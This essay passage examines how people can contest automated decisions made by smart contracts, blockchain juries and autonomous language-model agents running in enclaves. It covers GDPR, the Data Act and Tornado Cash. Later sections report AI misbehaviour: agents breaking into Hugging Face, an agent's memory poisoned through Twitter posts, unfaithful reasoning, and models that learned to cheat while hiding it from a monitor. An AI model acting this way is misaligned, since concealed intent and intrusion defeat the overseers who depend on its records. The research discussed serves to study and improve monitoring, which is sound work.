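An appeal might succeed because the classifier wrongly labeled bare winter branches as lost vegetation. The proof in the second step would still be valid. The jury therefore decides whether the result should count, without changing the computation.

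The design has two kinds of juror. Voters stake a small deposit and receive images at random, while certifiers stake a larger deposit and choose which images to judge. Each juror first publishes a commitment to a vote and reveals the vote later, so that nobody can copy the others. A juror who fails to reveal a vote loses the whole deposit. If the certifiers reach no clear result, the voters decide alone.

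A vote's weight depends on the juror's stake *s* and reputation *r*:

weight = √*s* × (*α*√*r* + (1 − *α*)*r*)

The designers set *α*, a number between 0 and 1, to control how much reputation counts. The square root is meant to stop rich jurors from dominating. At the lowest reputation, 1, the bracket equals 1, so a juror with a stake of 100 has a weight of 10 and one with a stake of 1 has a weight of 1. But a juror who split the stake of 100 equally among 100 accounts would have a total weight of 100. Minimum stakes limit splitting, but only checking jurors' identities would prevent it, and blockchains usually don't check them.

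Jurors gain a point of reputation if their vote matches the final verdict and lose one if it does not. They also win or lose money. The losing side of the appeal pays a bounty, of which 40% is for the voters and 60% for the certifiers. If the bounty is 100, a voter with 10% of the total stake and 20% of the total reputation gains ½ × 40 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 6 for agreeing with the verdict and loses 6 for disagreeing. A certifier with the same shares gains or loses 9.

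The bounty would deter some landowners from appealing, since they would have to pay it if they lost. A European bank could not charge a loan applicant this way, because the GDPR requires data controllers to act on such requests free of charge unless the requests are unfounded or excessive.

### What the jurors see

The jurors receive a heat map marking the parts of the image that raised the similarity score. The method, Score-CAM, uses activation maps from the network. Each activation map is a grid of numbers that shows where in the image a layer of the network detected a certain pattern.

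The provider stretches each activation map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask, so that only the areas where the pattern appeared remain visible. It runs the classifier on the masked image and subtracts the score for a baseline image to get a value *Sₖ* for map *k*. The map's weight is then

*αₖ* = exp(*Sₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*Sⱼ*)

If three maps have values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The heat map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with any negative numbers set to zero. Esposito and colleagues chose Score-CAM because it needs only repeated runs of the model, while more common methods use gradients, which take a lot of computation to prove.

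The proof is meant to guard against a provider that might want to mislead the jury. The provider could highlight irrelevant features to defend a wrong score, or make a correct score look absurd so that the jury overturns it.

The proof covers the runs on the masked images and the final weighted sum, but not the activation maps. The provider extracts these maps outside the proof and publishes a hash of them. The hash prevents the provider from swapping the maps afterwards, but it does not show that the committed model produced them from the disputed image. A dishonest provider could invent a map that points to a corner of the field, publish its hash and correctly prove every later step. Jurors could detect this by recomputing the maps, but they would need at least the first layers of the model.

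### What the appeal costs

Esposito and colleagues tested two small networks on a laptop, converting each to whole numbers with two settings, one that used fewer resources and one that was more exact. The times in the table are total processor time, and the last column assumes the transaction fees they used.

| Parameters | Setting | Time to prove one score | Time to check | Cost to check on Ethereum |
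|---|---|---|---|---|
| 463 | Cheaper | 57 s | 0.04 s | 0.005 ether |
| 463 | More exact | 1,097 s | 0.24 s | 0.007 ether |
| 23,365 | Cheaper | 1,085 s | 0.23 s | 0.005 ether |
| 23,365 | More exact | 1,895 s | 0.48 s | 0.008 ether |

The setting can noticeably change the score. On a test pair in which the second image showed fewer plants, the larger network gave a similarity of 0.074. The more exact circuit gave 0.072, while the one that needs less computation gave 0.034. Both circuits' scores are far below the pass mark of 0.5, but an error of that size could change the outcome of a closer case.

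The researchers proved an explanation only for the smaller network, which has three activation maps. Proving the classifier's runs on the masked images took 169 seconds, and proving the final heat map took 42. Combining the proofs of the runs into one, so that the contract has less to check, took about 7,950 seconds, or more than two hours. The combined proof takes 0.44 seconds to verify, but making it requires a 35-gigabyte key, which is larger than the laptop's memory.

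Without a proof, computing the same heat map takes about four seconds. Esposito and colleagues calculate that a proof saves processor time overall only if about 2,250 jurors would otherwise each compute the map, and they call such a jury impractical. But jurors need the model to compute the map. If the provider keeps the model secret, they need a proof to get a trustworthy explanation.

On the paper's illustrative figures, the automated system uses less processor time than sending every case to a jury only if no more than one landowner in five appeals. The paper assumes a jury of 50 and counts each juror's work as 100 seconds of processor time, or 5,000 seconds per case. Sending five cases straight to a jury would therefore take 25,000 seconds. Proving five scores from the smaller network takes 285 seconds, and each appeal with a proved explanation adds 5,000 for the jury and about 8,160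 for the proofs. The total is about 13,400 seconds with one appeal and about 26,600 with two. This comparison is only a rough guide because it leaves out the one-off setup and treats jurors' time as if it were a computer's.

The smaller network also got the test pair wrong, giving the thinner vegetation a passing score of 0.604. The landowner would have received credits for missing trees and had no reason to complain, so the error would have stood unless a supervisory body appealed.

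The prototype includes the proofs and the contract that checks them, but the voting and payments have only been designed. The published part of the proof contains only the score. A working version would also have to publish the hash of the image and a request number, or a landowner could reuse a valid proof from a greener field.

### Do jurors who are paid to agree decide correctly?

Esposito and colleagues did not test whether a jury would reach good verdicts, but similar juries already exist. The best known is Kleros, a blockchain court that draws jurors at random from people who have staked its currency, with larger stakes giving a higher chance of being drawn. Jurors who vote for the final ruling share the fees and part of the other jurors' stakes. A losing party can pay to appeal to a jury about twice the size.

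The theory behind Kleros is that when people cannot consult each other, the truth is the most obvious answer to agree on. A juror who only wants to match the others will say that the sky is blue. The theory is plausible for simple facts, but less so when the obvious answer is wrong.

Larger juries help only if jurors tend to be right. If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of a 3-person jury is right 65% of the time and the majority of a 15-person jury 79% of the time. If a misleading photograph cuts each juror's chance to 40%, those figures fall to 35% and 21%, so an appeal to the larger jury would make a wrong decision more likely.

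Jurors who are paid to agree are not independent either. Suppose a juror believes the landowner is right but expects the others to trust the classifier. She will probably lose money and reputation if she votes honestly. In the carbon credit system, all the jurors see the same score and heat map, so siding with the classifier may be the safest way to match the majority. Jurors who spot its mistakes would lose reputation, and with it their influence on later cases.

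A briber can also exploit the payments to jurors. In an attack Buterin described in 2015, each juror earns 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises 11 to anyone who votes for the false answer if the true answer wins. If the true answer wins, a false vote now earns 11 and a true vote 10. If the false answer wins, a false vote earns 10 and a true vote nothing, so voting falsely pays more either way. If every juror follows this reasoning, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing. Appeals make the attack riskier because the briber must be able to pay a larger jury each time.

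A dispute in March 2025 shows how such a vote can fail. The betting site Polymarket settles disputed bets through UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote on what happened. One bet was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The voters chose "yes", although the two countries had signed nothing. One holder reportedly cast about five million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its guidance to users but did not refund those who lost.

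This is only one case, and UMA weights votes by money, an influence that Kleros's random draws and the square root in *Cognitive oracles* are meant to reduce. Still, the case shows that a token vote can get a simple factual question wrong. Broader evidence is hard to get. A blockchain court can publish how often its jurors agree, but to measure how often they are right, someone would have to decide the same cases independently.

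A loan applicant would have further reasons to avoid such a jury. To judge her debt, anonymous jurors would have to see her bank records, which are more private than satellite images of a field. No one would check that the jurors had the competence and training that the AI Act will require of people who oversee high-risk systems.

Blockchain juries can work alongside ordinary law. In a rental dispute in Mexico, an arbitrator referred the question to a Kleros jury and adopted its answer in a formal award, which a state court enforced in 2021. Because the anonymous jurors' verdict had to pass through a named arbitrator and a judge, someone could have refused to enforce it if it had been absurd.

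### Irreversible code under the GDPR

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR, issued the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding law, but they indicate how the authorities will treat a complaint.

The EDPB accepts that running a smart contract can amount to an automated decision under Article 22. If it does, the controller must provide human intervention and let the person contest the decision "even if the smart contract has already been performed", regardless of what the blockchain records. This duty concerns the effect of the computation, so a bank must be able to give a refused applicant a different answer even if the original refusal stays on the ledger.

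The right to have personal data corrected is harder to satisfy. According to the EDPB, a controller can sometimes do so with a later transaction that cancels the earlier one, as in the loan example. The mistaken entry remains visible. When correcting the data requires erasing it, the controller has to use the same methods as for a deletion request.

Those methods depend on keeping readable data off the chain from the start. The bank could store the applicant's file on its own computers and put only a commitment to it on the blockchain. If the commitment scheme hides its contents perfectly, the string left on the chain reveals nothing once the bank deletes the file and the random number used to make the commitment. A hash with a long random number gives similar protection as long as the hash function remains secure. Encrypted data is riskier on a permanent ledger because computers may eventually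 break the encryption. The EDPB advises against storing personal data on a blockchain in readable, encrypted or hashed form if it can be avoided.

If the bank has already written her debt of 3 on a public chain in plain text, it may have no way to comply with the law. The bank cannot use the technical impossibility of deletion as a defence, and her consent would not excuse it either. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) also rejected the argument that immutability overrides the GDPR, along with requests to exempt some public blockchains because they are decentralised. It recommends permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part, because they make it clearer who is responsible.

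The guidelines do not explain how to tell when a cancelling transaction is enough. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, lists this among the questions the EDPB missed an opportunity to settle.

A case about a paper register may provide a partial answer. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, 2026) summarises the October 2026 opinion in the case, *Bisdom Gent* (C-12/25), by Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice. In her view, a person who objects to the continued use of his data may seek erasure unless the Church can show compelling grounds to keep it. If erasure is required, the Church must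 make the identifying details unreadable. A cancelling transaction on a public blockchain resembles crossing out a line, because anyone can still read the original entry. The opinion does not bind the Court, and it concerns erasure after an objection, not the correction of a mistake. If the Court agrees with it, though, controllers will find it harder to argue that cancelling an entry is as good as deleting it.

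### A legal duty to build in a stop

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements to include a way to stop them. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* lists the requirements: robust access controls, an archive of the transactions and code, a way to stop or interrupt the contract safely, and consistency with the agreement it carries out. These requirements apply to companies that sell applications using smart contracts and to people who deploy such contracts for others.

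If a farmer agreed to send data from his tractors to an insurer through a smart contract, Article 36 would require the company that deployed the contract to be able to stop it. The article would not cover the bank's lending contract, which grants loans and does not carry out a data-sharing agreement. A stop function would not help the applicant much anyway, because it only prevents further executions and she needs somebody to reverse one that has already happened.

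In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36, as Bird & Bird's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* reports. The same proposal would reword Article 22 of the GDPR. In April, the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) kept the deletion on the grounds that terms such as "robustness" had no agreed standards, that it was unclear how companies should assess their compliance, and that the duty to include a safe stop might be incompatible with public blockchains. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) also supports deletion, on the ground that the article is impracticable.

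A contract on a public blockchain can have a safe stop, because a developer can write a pause function for it, and many do. A safe stop does rule out a contract that nobody has any power over, and some developers consider that lack of control the main attraction.

The article is still in force, and the Omnibus law that postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 did not change it. The data proposal is separate, as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains. Member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on that proposal on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported that, as of 24 November, negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had adopted its own position.

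If the article is removed, EU law will lose a rule about how certain smart contracts must be built. The GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions will remain, and a bank that uses a smart contract will have to work out for itself how to provide them.

### Code that nobody owns

American judges have considered what the law can do about a program that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a set of Ethereum contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay into a common pool and can later withdraw to a new account by using a zero-knowledge proof to show that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the pool contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money.

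Six Tornado Cash users sued to overturn the US Treasury's sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its power to block the property of foreign persons. The judges reasoned that an owner of property can keep others from using it, but no one can keep anyone from using Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts, so they are not property. The judges also held that they are not contracts in the legal sense, because there is no other party to the agreement, or a service, because they run without human effort. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

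The ruling interprets one sanctions law and does not give immutable code a general exemption or protect the people who write it. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges.

The judges' reasoning in *Van Loon* covered only the contracts that nobody could change. A developer who keeps a key can correct a mistake for an affected person, but a regulator can also hold that developer responsible for what the program does. The ruling therefore gives some developers a reason to destroy the keys that an appeal would require.

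The inability to alter execution matters less when the lender is a bank, because a court can order the bank to pay the borrower from its own funds, regardless of what the smart contract has recorded. Some smart contracts instead lend money pooled by anonymous investors, with no bank involved. If one of these sold a borrower's collateral because of a wrong price, and its developers had given up their keys, the borrower could prove the mistake in court and still have nobody to collect from.

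## What can be explained when a language-model agent runs without an operator?

A smart contract that nobody controls at least follows fixed rules that anyone can read. Some developers have given language models similar independence by building agents, which are programs that run a model in a loop. The model receives a description of its situation and chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again.

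The most independent of these agents run inside an enclave. Each one creates the secret key to its cryptocurrency wallet there, so nobody outside, including the person who launched it, can spend its money or sign messages for it. It acts by sending transactions to a blockchain and pays for its own computing.

Suppose an agent like this lends money pooled by anonymous investors and refuses the applicant. The blockchain records the refusal, and an attestation shows which program was running. But there is no loan officer to reread her file, and the decision came from billions of weights instead of a formula with three numbers.

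Most existing agents fall short of this ideal. A manager interviewed by Hu and colleagues for *Trustless Autonomy* pointed out that their models usually run elsewhere and the agents do much of their business on centralised platforms. An attestation of such an agent's program would not cover the model that made the decision. Another interviewee had built an agent that ran entirely in an enclave, and its developer could not log in to its email or Twitter account.

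### Why builders prefer machines to custodians

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked on these agents, mostly developers and founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten public recordings of talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum where Buterin spoke.

The builders' main motive was distrust of the people who usually manage other people's money. In cryptocurrency markets, the founder of a new token sometimes sells a large holding at once, leaving other holders with a nearly worthless asset. One developer said investors trust an agent because it holds the keys itself, so no human can do this to them. Another argued that depositors can be sure nobody has hijacked an agent only if it runs in an enclave and proves each decision. Others valued the public record of votes and payments, which lets anyone compare what an agent did with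 what it was supposed to do.

These are good answers to the problem of a dishonest custodian, but they do little to show whether the model itself is reliable. Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models, along with errors, bias and invented facts, although one interviewee claimed that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Hu and colleagues conclude that builders face a dilemma, because removing human intervention protects people from a dishonest operator but leaves nobody to correct an unreliable model.

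According to one developer, people kept mentioning a certain token on Twitter to an agent in Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that issue their own tokens, until the agent's memory falsely recorded that it owned the token. An ordinary operator could have deleted the false memory, but it stays if nobody can access the enclave. The same trick could make a lending agent falsely record that an applicant had defaulted.

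The interviews are better evidence of why people build these agents than of how well the agents work. Hu and colleagues found many interviewees through referrals from earlier ones and did not interview people whom an agent had harmed or refused.

### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Such agents became famous through Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey launched on Twitter in June 2024 as performance art. Its absurd posts attracted a large following, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. GOAT, a token associated with the chatbot, was briefly worth $1 billion in total. Accounts differ even on who created the token. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that the chatbot issued it, while Hu and colleagues say its fans did.

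Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with trustees to guide its development. This suggests he still had enough control to hand the assets over. Someone who lost money on GOAT could therefore have asked him, or any later trustees, what they had allowed the chatbot to do. He or the trustees might still have been unable to explain why the model wrote a particular post.

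Spore.fun, which a team at the company Phala Network launched in December 2024, came closer to having no operator. Each agent ran in Phala's enclaves, issued a token and was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds. Under the rules Hu and Rong describe, an agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create new agents with slightly altered settings. An agent that didn't reach this value within a set time, such as 14 days, would shut down, and its remaining money would go into a common fund. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations, but only the original was still running by May 2025.

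A developer gave Hu and colleagues a different version of the stop rule, in which the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Both versions depend on what traders will pay, not on how the agent behaves, so the rule would stop an honest agent whose token nobody wanted and could leave a profitably dishonest one running. Stopping an agent also does not explain its earlier actions.

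People also had more influence over Spore.fun than its motto, "AI must be created only by AI", implies. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent agent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. When traders began buying up new tokens as soon as they appeared, someone hastily patched the launch procedure. These people could have explained the rules the agents ran under, even if not each decision.

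### Does every safeguard bring back a trusted party?

Builders in the study proposed several ways to keep some control over an agent:

- A group of people can share the keys and jointly approve an upgrade or freeze the agent.
- Human "counsellors" can veto unusual or risky actions.
- Outside companies can withdraw the data feeds or model access that the agent depends on, which one developer said would make most of today's agents collapse.

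*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he whose account passwords and wallet keys stayed in an enclave until a timed release, so no developer could act as the agent during the run.

These safeguards would help the refused applicant to different degrees. People who can freeze the agent may be unable to see inside it, so they could not tell her anything about the refusal. A data supplier could stop all its lending, but that would not correct one wrong refusal. Counsellors are more promising, because somebody has to give them enough information to judge a decision. But blocking a refusal does not produce a loan, so they would also need the power to approve one.

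One objection is that each safeguard gives power back to someone users must trust. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a kill switch defeats the purpose of trustlessness because it keeps human control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores the same problem through fiction, imagining a technical standard from 2035 that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a named heir. The system then needs a way to prove that an owner has died, then protection against false death reports, then stronger identity checks. Each fix adds another registrar, notary or court to a network built to avoid them, and in the last round an agent still passes every check with an owner who does not exist.

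This is a thought experiment, and real designs might stop well before that point. The objection also depends on the assumption that a trusted party must be as powerful as the old operator. A counsellor who can block or approve a loan within fixed limits, but cannot move the pool's money anywhere else, has little opportunity to steal it. Although the agent would no longer be fully trustless (few existing agents are), investors would keep most of their protection against theft, and the applicant would have somebody to appeal to.

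### Who owes the explanation?

When the applicant asks why the agent refused her, the developer may truthfully reply that he gave up control at launch, the company hosting the enclave that it cannot see inside, and the token holders that they voted only on general policy.

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, argue that responsibility is spread across designers, infrastructure providers, investors and the people who govern the protocol. They place agents on a spectrum of "infrastructural hardness", or how strongly the underlying systems resist intervention or collapse. An agent on a single rented server ranks low because the hosting company can switch it off. An agent that runs across many independent machines and holds its own keys ranks much higher.

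Sources disagree about whether anyone is responsible for an agent that runs without an operator. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, treats the agent as a tool of delegation, so a person or institution remains legally responsible for what it does. Singapore's government took a similar view in its January 2026 governance framework for AI agents, which holds organisations legally accountable for their agents' behaviour, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, warn that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models are "agentic", since this can shift blame from the company to the model.

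One of the builders reached much the same conclusion as Gong. He told Hu and colleagues that his team had not launched the token linked to its agent, but he thought the team remained legally responsible because it controlled whether the agent kept running.

In Europe, the GDPR would place the duty on whoever decided why and how to process the applicant's data. A developer who wrote the lending instructions and released the agent would struggle to deny making that decision, even if he cannot change it now. European data protection authorities have already rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for blockchains that don't comply. A court would therefore probably start with the developer, if the applicant could find out who he was.

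The responsible person may also have nothing to tell her, which is a harder problem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could contain them, and in August the research organisation METR published an investigation of their behaviour and reasoning. If the agents had run in sealed enclaves that released no records, OpenAI could have accepted full responsibility and still been unable to give METR the evidence.

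Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider systems that would go further and earn enough to sustain themselves without continuing human involvement. They say that no complete example exists yet, and they class Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as partial ones. One remedy they discuss is limited legal personality, under which an agent could be sued, fined and required to carry insurance. They warn that full legal personhood could shield the people behind the agent from liability. They prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping liable the developers and others who materially enabled or benefited from its deployment, especially those who left out required safeguards.

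Seizing the funds may be difficult because, as Qu and colleagues also note, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the blockchain. It could work for tokens that the issuer can still freeze. Even then, the applicant would get compensation at most, and no explanation of the decision. Keeping people liable is more useful for obtaining explanations, because a developer who expects to answer for an agent's decisions has a reason to make it record them, and to give somebody access to the records, before giving up his keys.

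### Would a signed record of the reasoning explain the decision?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends that agents keep "decision journals" containing this reasoning and the agents' inputs and actions. *TRUST* (2026) proposes auditing the full record of each run and attesting successful runs on a blockchain. A lending agent's enclave could sign the applicant's file, the model's reasoning and the refusal together, so that nobody could rewrite the reasons later.

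Suppose the signed record reads, "Refused because her debt is high compared with her income." The signature shows that the agent produced this text before it refused her, but not that her debt caused the refusal. The record would still be authentic if the agent had also read an angry post about her from a former landlord, refused her because of it, and written only about debt.

The record may also be incomplete if the agent queries a model that another company runs, because the agent can record only what that company returns. OpenAI, for example, has given its customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text.

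Researchers call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

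A second experiment rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time.

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so these tests may make written reasoning look less reliable than it is on harder tasks. Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that models struggle to hide what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without written steps. METR repeated the Anthropic design in 2025 with hints that took work to use, and the models almost always revealed they were using them.

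Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of such patterns was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test detects only reasoning that contradicts itself, so it would miss a consistent hidden bias.

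A loan refusal is closer to the simple hints than to the difficult tasks, because the model can react to a postcode or a hostile post in one step, without needing to write out intermediate steps. Its written reasoning is therefore least reliable at revealing the influences a refused applicant would most want to discover.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to an investigator. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. An agent whose developers trained it to produce acceptable-looking reasons could also learn to leave its real intentions out of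 its reasoning.

OpenAI defines "monitorability" as how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from evidence such as its reasoning. In December 2025, its researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that models which reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and that training at the scale they had studied did little to reduce monitorability. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. A signed record of Astra's reasoning would be just as authentic as one from an earlier model, but weaker evidence of why the model acted. Upgrading an agent's model could therefore make its records less informative, even if they are kept in the same way.

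*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) avoids relying on the agent's reasoning. The agent can plan in any way, but it cannot carry out a high-risk action until independent sources have signed evidence for each precondition and a fixed policy has checked that evidence. A lending agent might need a credit bureau's signature on the applicant's debt and an employer's on her income. If the policy refused her because her debt was above a limit, she would know the actual reason and which figure to dispute. The design would have to treat refusals as high-risk actions too, or the agent could turn her down without any evidence. It also works only for lending criteria that can be written as fixed rules, and whatever the rules leave to the model's judgement remains unexplained.

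### Reading the model's internal states

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's output in the intermediate numbers it computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate size of the answer while another determined its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

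Internal states can also show when a model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models. On easy factual questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it, which means that much of the text that followed had little to do with reaching it. On difficult science questions, the written reasoning more closely tracked changes in the answer indicated by the model's internal values.

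The enclave is an obstacle here, because it hides these internal values from outsiders. The interpretability tool would have to run inside it, as part of the code that the attestation covers. Suppose researchers trained a probe to detect whether a model was representing an applicant as living in a poor neighbourhood. If **h** is the list of internal values at some point in the run, a simple probe calculates

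*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*

where the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training, and a high *s* means that the model probably represents her that way. The enclave could sign *s* along with the refusal. The applicant would get one relevant fact about the decision, and the model and her file would stay secret.

A high score would show that the information was present in the model, but the model might not have used it. To test whether it did, the enclave could remove the part of **h** that lies along **w**, let the model finish from there and see whether the decision changed. It could also run the model again without the landlord's post. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one repetition would not be enough. If the agent refused the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with the post and 3 of 20 without it, she would have strong evidence that the post mattered, regardless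 of the agent's written reasoning.

These tests also have limits. Probes make mistakes, and removing one direction from the internal values can disturb others. The Anthropic researchers said their more detailed tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each extra run also costs money, which the agent or the applicant would have to pay.

Somebody must also decide what to test for. If the developers install a fixed set of probes and then give up their keys, the enclave can test only for what they thought of before launch. An ombudsperson who later suspected a new kind of bias could not test for it.
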